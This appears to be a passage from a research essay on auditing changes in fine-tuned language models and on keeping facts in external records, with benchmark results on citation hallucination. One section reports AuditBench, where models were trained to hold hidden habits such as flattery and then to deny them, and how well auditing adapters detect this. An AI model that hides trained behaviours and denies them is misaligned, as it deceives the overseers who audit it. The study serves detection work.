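| Training subject | Activation differences | Activation oracle | Trained descriptions | Up to five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
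| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The descriptions worked better than asking questions but worse than the simpler activation method, which needs no training. Most descriptions began with a remark about style, such as "blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject only in passing, so the agent reading them concluded that the training had mainly changed the style.

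In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) train an adapter that can be added to any retrained version of one original model and makes it answer questions such as "What task have you been finetuned on?" The adapter learns from hundreds of retrained models, each paired with a correct description. Because the adapter soon memorises so few examples, the researchers create more by averaging the weights of two retrained models and combining their descriptions.

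In an easy test, Gemma 3 1B had learned to act as a fan of some topic after a trigger phrase, and the adapter's answers scored between 4 and 5 out of 5. AuditBench, a harder test, has 56 versions of Qwen3-14B with habits such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, which were trained further to deny those habits. The paper reports that *WaXup* increased the share of answers that identified the right habit by 4.7 percentage points, or 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%. In the most difficult version of the test, the share rose from about 8.2% to 8.5%.

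These rates don't include false alarms. The adapter learned only from models that had some behaviour to describe, so it may produce a convincing description even for a model in which nothing important changed.

Verbal descriptions of activations can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Blasi Núñez and colleagues mention other research that found similar tools prone to vague or hallucinated output. Their own tool is rewarded in training when the activations can be rebuilt from the description as a whole, so one invented detail may barely reduce the reward. A developer who used such a description to check for hallucinations would need independent evidence that it was accurate, such as a steering experiment.

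### Comparing answers without looking inside

Many of these studies compare their method with an agent that can ask only a few questions, which is a weak baseline because a developer can easily collect thousands of answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger baseline in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave both models 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers. A program then grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives more harmful advice".

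They checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts with two measures:

frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the predicted model shows it more / prompts where it appears

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, meaning that the behaviour appeared on only 17 of the 500 prompts and the retrained model showed it more every time. An agent limited to five questions could easily have missed it.

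The comparison also found side effects that nobody had planted. The Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. In both this model and a retrained Gemma, the method detected an increase in factual hallucinations. For Gemma, this hypothesis applied to 26.5% of prompts and was correct for 72% of those, which means the retrained model hallucinated more on roughly 95 prompts and the original on 37. A language model made these judgements, so the counts need checking by hand, but someone correcting a fact would want to know about this kind of side effect.

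Kempf and colleagues found this approach about as accurate as one that uses a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder belonged to a third model that read the answers, so neither approach used the activations of the models being compared. The result therefore doesn't show that looking inside those models is pointless.

Both approaches also missed the change the researchers were looking for in Gemma, a hidden assumption that the user is female. Few prompts gave the model a chance to show this assumption, and it rarely did even then. The researchers think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. They also point out that their measures evaluate only the differences a method reports, so they can't show how many it missed.

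### From planted changes to ordinary training

Most of these test models learned one narrow thing, while commercial post-training combines many tasks and methods. Minder and colleagues warn that the test models are therefore poor substitutes for broadly trained ones. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, the trace they relied on mostly disappeared, though sometimes the models also learned the planted change less well.

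Some evidence comes from broader changes. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama model that had learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which correctly identify the new habit of thinking aloud but don't show whether any facts changed. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google hadn't documented. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, which they confirmed by counting. But the main differences they found were in format and tone, which are easy to see in almost any answer.

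The tools can also fail after broad training. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried their description tool on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, it could no longer reconstruct the activations well enough to be usable. Boëlle and colleagues report that large changes in the training method, such as a switch from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, remain difficult for their tool.

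Researchers draw different conclusions from this record. Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps in any audit, because it takes little compute and can suggest what to investigate. Boëlle and colleagues imagine training a single adapter that could inspect all future versions of a model and even certify them. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the methods they studied haven't been tested enough to serve as audits on their own.

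Good evidence supports using several of these methods to point an investigator towards narrow changes she hadn't thought to look for, which she can then confirm with ordinary tests. Using a method to certify a model would require knowing how often it misses real changes and how often it reports changes that didn't happen. Success at finding deliberately planted changes doesn't establish either rate for ordinary post-training.

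### Checking a corrected fact

Suppose the developer who corrected "Sydney" to "Canberra" wants to know which of three things happened: the fact changed, the model became more cautious, or something unrelated changed. The table gives a reasonable estimate of what each method could show her today:

| Method | The fact changed | More cautious | Something unrelated changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Subject of the training, if it was narrow | Not established | Only if it affects most text |
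| Diff Mining | Related words, but not the claim | Perhaps, through words such as "sorry" | Some changes in vocabulary |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Yes, in two planted cases | A change in refusals, but not its size | If it is among the few features inspected |
| Trained descriptions of activations | Sometimes the subject | Not established | Not established |
| *WaXup* | Not tested on single facts | Not established | Not established |
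| Comparing many answers | If the prompts ask about it | Yes, by counting refusals | Common changes, but not rare ones |

She hardly needs these methods for the first question, because she can ask the model for Australia's capital in a few hundred different ways. A crosscoder could add evidence about how the model produces the new answer. But in the planted cases, the model had learned several related false claims by training on many documents. None of the test models had received a knowledge edit, which changes much less.

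Caution is harder to identify inside the model. The refusal feature that Kassem and colleagues found responded to harmful requests and apologies, not to gaps in the model's knowledge. The commit-abstain circuit described earlier might be a better place to look, but even a clear change there wouldn't show whether the model had forgotten facts. To find out, the developer would still have to make the model answer the questions it had declined.

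Model diffing is most useful for the third question, because testing a model on chosen questions can't reveal a problem that the tester didn't think of. For instance, when Kocher and colleagues mixed web text into the cake training, the boosted tokens often included pornographic ones, which nobody had intended. They suggest that earlier training had suppressed this vocabulary and that the web text brought it back. A developer who saw those tokens would know to test for obscene answers.

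When these methods find no difference, the result is much harder to interpret. Most of them look for differences on text unrelated to the correction, where a perfect correction would leave none and a harmful change that appears only in rare conversations could leave almost none. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how small a side effect each method can reliably detect. They could measure this by adding known side effects of different sizes to ordinary post-training runs, then running the same methods on the resulting models and on copies without the side effects.

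## Keeping knowledge outside the weights

Developers need model diffing because they can't read a change to the weights directly. They can avoid much of this problem by keeping facts outside the weights, where people can read and correct them, and giving them to the model when it needs them. The outside source can be a collection of documents, a database, a calculator or a physics simulator. The model still relies on its weights to request the right information and turn the result into an answer.

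### Documents, queries and calculators

The most common design is retrieval. A program splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and adds those passages to the prompt. In web search, a search engine chooses the pages, and the developer doesn't control what they contain.

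This kind of ranking measures similarity without checking whether a passage is true. A question about Australia's capital could bring up a 1920 newspaper article that describes Melbourne as the seat of government, which was correct at the time.

A query to a knowledge graph, meaning a database of triples such as Wikidata, is more exact. The model translates the question into a triple with a gap, and a program fills the gap:

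(Australia, capital, ?) → Canberra

Queries can also have several steps. "Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" becomes:

(Paisley Park Records, founder, x) and (x, sibling, ?)

If an editor has added Nicholas Carminowe to Prince's siblings, this query returns him too, because the program follows the links each time it runs. ROME's edits mostly failed on questions of this kind. But the graph doesn't supply every consequence of an edit. Carminowe's own entry won't list Prince unless an editor adds the reverse statement or a programmer writes a rule that makes sibling links go both ways.

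Nobody needs to store the answers to arithmetic and counting problems. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but a model that can run code could write a one-line program to count them.

### Training a model to look facts up

An ordinary model that uses retrieval still has facts in its weights, and these may disagree with the documents. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) tries to reduce this overlap during pretraining. The training text includes lookups, each followed by the value that the database returned, and the loss skips those values:

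loss = −(sum of log p(token) over all tokens except the looked-up values)

Suppose a training sentence about Australia includes a lookup of its capital. Ordinary pretraining would adjust the weights to make "Canberra" more probable at that point. Here the returned value has no effect on the loss, so training teaches the model to make the lookup instead of memorising its result.

When the trained model answers a question, it works as follows:

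1. The model produces a marker that starts a lookup.
2. It writes a query that names an entity and a relation, such as Australia and capital.
3. A program converts the query into a list of numbers and finds the database entry with the closest match.
4. The program adds the value from that entry to the text, and the model continues writing.

Approximate matching helps when the model's query contains "seat of government" but the database uses "capital". It can also return the wrong entry, since a query for the capital of Georgia could match either Tbilisi or Atlanta.

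The researchers found that their models predicted unseen text better throughout training than ordinary models did. They suggest that a model can use its capacity for other things if it doesn't have to learn rare facts. The improvement is weak evidence of factual accuracy, though, because a sentence is easier to predict once a lookup has supplied the fact it contains. The method also can't guarantee that the weights contain none of the facts in the database. A model might still learn Australia's capital from a passage about the country's parliament if the passage included no lookup.

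### World models as interfaces

A table of facts doesn't help much with the story of Ana's marble, because nobody has recorded what happened to the marble. A physics simulator can calculate what happens from a description of the scene.

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) argue for connecting language models to explicit models of this kind. They distinguish instrumental knowledge, the ability to give good answers across many tasks, from worldly knowledge, which depends on a world model. They use "world model" to mean a simplified representation that preserves the causal structure of real things, such as how objects move when pushed.

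To illustrate the difference, they asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it chose the wrong answer eight times out of ten. They suggest the model may have compared how plausible the phrases were. A simulator would give the same result for both questions because it works with shapes rather than the words for them. GPT-4 is now old, and two wordings are little evidence about language models in general.

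Yildirim and Paul propose that a world model could serve as an interface for engineers to program, which the weights of a language model don't provide. Gravity shows what this could look like. If air resistance is negligible, an object that falls from a height h lands after:

time = √(2h / g)

On Earth, g is about 9.81 metres per second squared, so a cup takes 0.39 seconds to fall from a table 0.75 metres high. If an engineer changes g to 1.62, the value on the Moon, the cup takes 0.96 seconds, and every other falling object in the simulation also takes about 2.5 times as long. Changing one readable number updates all the results that depend on it, whereas knowledge editing often leaves related answers unchanged.

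In a combined system, the language model would translate the user's story into a scene, and the simulator would calculate the outcome. If the translation left out the lid that Ana screwed onto the cup, the simulator would correctly calculate that a marble falls out of an open cup, and the answer would be wrong. A tester who read the scene could at least see that the lid was missing.

Yildirim and Paul wrote an opinion article and didn't test such a system. They also hope that engineers and users could write their values and safety measures into a world model as explicit constraints. That looks much harder than programming gravity, because people don't agree on an equation for honesty as they do for a falling cup.

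### One correction by two routes

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot that retrieves passages from the company's own records. The chatbot names Sydney as Australia's capital, and the company finds the same mistake in a record. It could correct the record, or it could fine-tune the model on varied questions with the answer "Canberra". The table compares the two:

| | Correcting the record | Retraining the model |
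|---|---|---|
| Read | Anyone with access can see the old and new values | The difference is a list of numbers without labels |
| Attribute | The log can show the editor, date and source | The developer can log the training data, but not show that a particular answer came from it |
| Test | The company can list the questions that the change could affect | Any answer could change |
| Reverse | An editor restores the old value | The developer reloads the old weights or removes an adapter, which also undoes everything else learned in that run |

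Correcting the record differs from retraining most in how it can be tested. The correction leaves the weights alone, so the model's probabilities can change only if its input changes. If a question retrieves exactly the same passages as before and the rest of the prompt is the same, the model computes the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences. This holds for every such question, including ones nobody has asked yet. No test or proof gives a comparable guarantee for a retrained model of this size.

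The company can use this to find the answers it needs to check. It runs the retrieval step on the past month's million questions, once with the old record and once with the new one, and lists the questions for which the passages differ. If there are 400, its staff can read all the new answers. The list also includes questions affected indirectly, such as one about Sydney's harbour that now brings up a different passage because the correction changed the ranking. If the company had retrained the model instead, any of the million answers could have changed.

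The guarantee doesn't hold for open web search, because other people can change the pages at any time. It is also limited because a corrected answer becomes part of the conversation and can affect the model's later replies.

One clear advantage of retraining is that it can change what the model states when retrieval fails. If the chatbot finds no record about Australia, it may again answer "Sydney" from its weights. The company could instruct the model to abstain when it finds nothing, but would then need to test whether that instruction works.

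### Finding the source and using it

A correct record guarantees a correct answer only if the program finds the record and the model uses it properly. If each step works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, both work about 90% of the time. A tester can check these two steps separately, unlike the steps inside a model.

She can check the retrieval step by asking about the capital in a few hundred different ways and counting how often the program finds the right record. Checking whether the model uses the record is harder, because the model might answer "Canberra" from its weights regardless of the record. She could change the record to "Perth" in a test copy and see whether the answer changes. But a model that repeats "Perth" will also repeat other false records, while one that still answers "Canberra" may be right to ignore an obvious mistake. A record of an invented hotel's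 check-in time makes a better test, because the weights can't contain the answer.

### What HalluHard found

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the sources models cite are real and support their claims. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on coding. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. The model being tested has to cite a source for its factual claims, except in coding.

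To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions on each of the first three subjects and all 200 on coding. They sampled up to five claims from each answer on law, research and medicine, and an automatic judge then made two checks:

- Reference: does the cited source exist, and are its details correct?
- Content: does the source support the claim?

The judge searches the web and can read full documents, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. In one example, a model claims that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The paper exists, but it requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails the second check.

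This standard is stricter than that of Liu and colleagues, because a true claim with the wrong source also fails. Coding uses a different measure, which counts a whole answer as a hallucination if it contains any invented import, installation step or function call. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
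|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that models with search do significantly better, which is true on average but not in every subject. With search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 2.1 points higher on legal cases, and Opus 4.5's was 3.3 points higher on coding. Both increases could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that search helped in either case. Turning on GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning made more difference on legal cases. Without search, its rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 33.5% at the default reasoning setting.

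Search tools also improved factual accuracy on Google's benchmark, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Hacks/Hackers advises some scepticism about the rankings, because a Google model came first.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often claims failed each check. These figures and the overall rates imply how often a real source failed to support the claim:

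unsupported share = (overall rate − reference failures) / (100 − reference failures)

| | Reference failures | Content failures | Share of real sources that didn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |

Search eliminated most invented references for both models, but it was less effective at ensuring that the source supported the claim, especially for GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 cited a real source after a search, the source failed to support the claim about half the time. A reader who checks only that the cited paper exists would miss these errors.

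One likely reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are mainly available as PDFs. Fan and colleagues also observed that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. The gap between the two models may therefore partly reflect which sources they chose rather than how carefully they used them.

Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released several newer ones, so these rates don't describe the best current systems. In the study, more capable models generally hallucinated less. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the GPT models, had an average hallucination rate of 85.1% without search.

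### Knowing when to look something up

Many systems let the model decide whether to search, so the weights also affect whether it consults an outside source. A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests this could go wrong when a question is about an obscure work. They wrote 350 short questions, some about invented works and others about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models hallucinated more on the obscure works and abstained more often on the invented ones.

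The researchers suggest that an obscure work leaves some traces in the training data, which makes a guess seem worthwhile. Similarly, a familiar name can suppress Claude's default refusal. If the same signal affects the decision to search, a model may skip the search on exactly the questions where it needs one. The experiment didn't measure decisions to search, so this is only a plausible risk. A developer can avoid it by making the system search before every factual answer, though this slows replies.

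### When sources disagree

Sources may conflict even when a search succeeds. Two web pages can give different dates for the same event, or a retrieved record can contradict what the user wrote. Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination requires a conflict policy for such cases, but having a policy doesn't ensure that the model follows it.

When statements in a knowledge graph conflict, a programmer can write code to choose between them, for example by taking the most recent one that cites a government source, and the program applies that rule every time. When the conflicting statements come from documents in a prompt, a developer can only state the rule as an instruction, and how well the model follows it depends on its weights. Retraining the model to handle conflicts better changes the weights, and that change is hard to verify.

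*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on factual questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Its hardest set consists of questions that models without step-by-step reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, almost never answer correctly. Search can therefore fail badly, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often it fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that such models get wrong.

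The conversation can be another source of conflict. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. Hallucination rates also rose over the three turns on the subjects that required citations, which Fan and colleagues think happens because the models build on their own earlier mistakes. In coding, however, rates fell as the questions became narrower. Correcting a record doesn't remove the old answer from an existing conversation, so a user may need to start a new conversation.

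### Knowledge that doesn't fit in a table

An important objection to keeping knowledge outside the weights is that much of what people know is common sense or skill, which nobody can write down in full. Suppose a traveller asks the company's chatbot whether she can visit a museum after her train arrives across town at 16:45. A record can supply the closing time of 17:00, but to advise her well, the chatbot must also allow for the time it takes to cross town and for a museum visit lasting more than a minute or two. Even Cyc's staff haven't finished writing such knowledge down.

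Writing down more rules wouldn't remove the need for skill either. A system still has to recognise that a rule about travel times applies to this question. A second rule could state when the first applies, but the system would then have to apply the second rule, and so on without end. At some point it has to use a rule without looking up how.

Simulators address part of the objection, because they put some common sense about objects into explicit equations. Nobody has comparable equations for predicting whether a joke will offend a colleague. Even in physics, current designs rely on skill stored in the language model's weights to translate a story into a scene.

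Perhaps people could instead learn to read the world models that form inside the weights. Yildirim and Paul describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in Othello. A linear probe could read the whole board from the model's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board position, the predicted moves changed to match, so the model was using the board information to make its predictions.

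But Othello is a small world, with 64 squares and a fixed set of rules, and the model needed more than a million training examples. Yildirim and Paul doubt that the result extends to most of what people write about. Even for colours, which are much simpler than intuitive physics, one study they cite found a correlation of only about 0.2 between how language models and people arrange them. Yildirim and Paul expect models trained on ordinary text to acquire only partial worldly knowledge in most realistic settings, though they note that partial knowledge is enough for many tasks. For example, a rough simulation can predict whether a liquid will flow left or right without predicting its exact path.

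The objection holds against any proposal to move all knowledge out of the weights. It is much weaker against moving capitals, opening hours and court citations, which people can easily put in a table. Many of these facts also change often, while the skill of reading a timetable doesn't. The travel company could therefore test thoroughly how its model reads records, keep the weights fixed, and correct facts every day without repeating those tests. If it corrected them by retraining, it would have to test a new model each time.

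Legal research needs both kinds of knowledge. A lookup in a complete collection of court records would have shown that *Varghese* doesn't exist. But a model still has to read a real opinion correctly to decide whether it supports a lawyer's argument.
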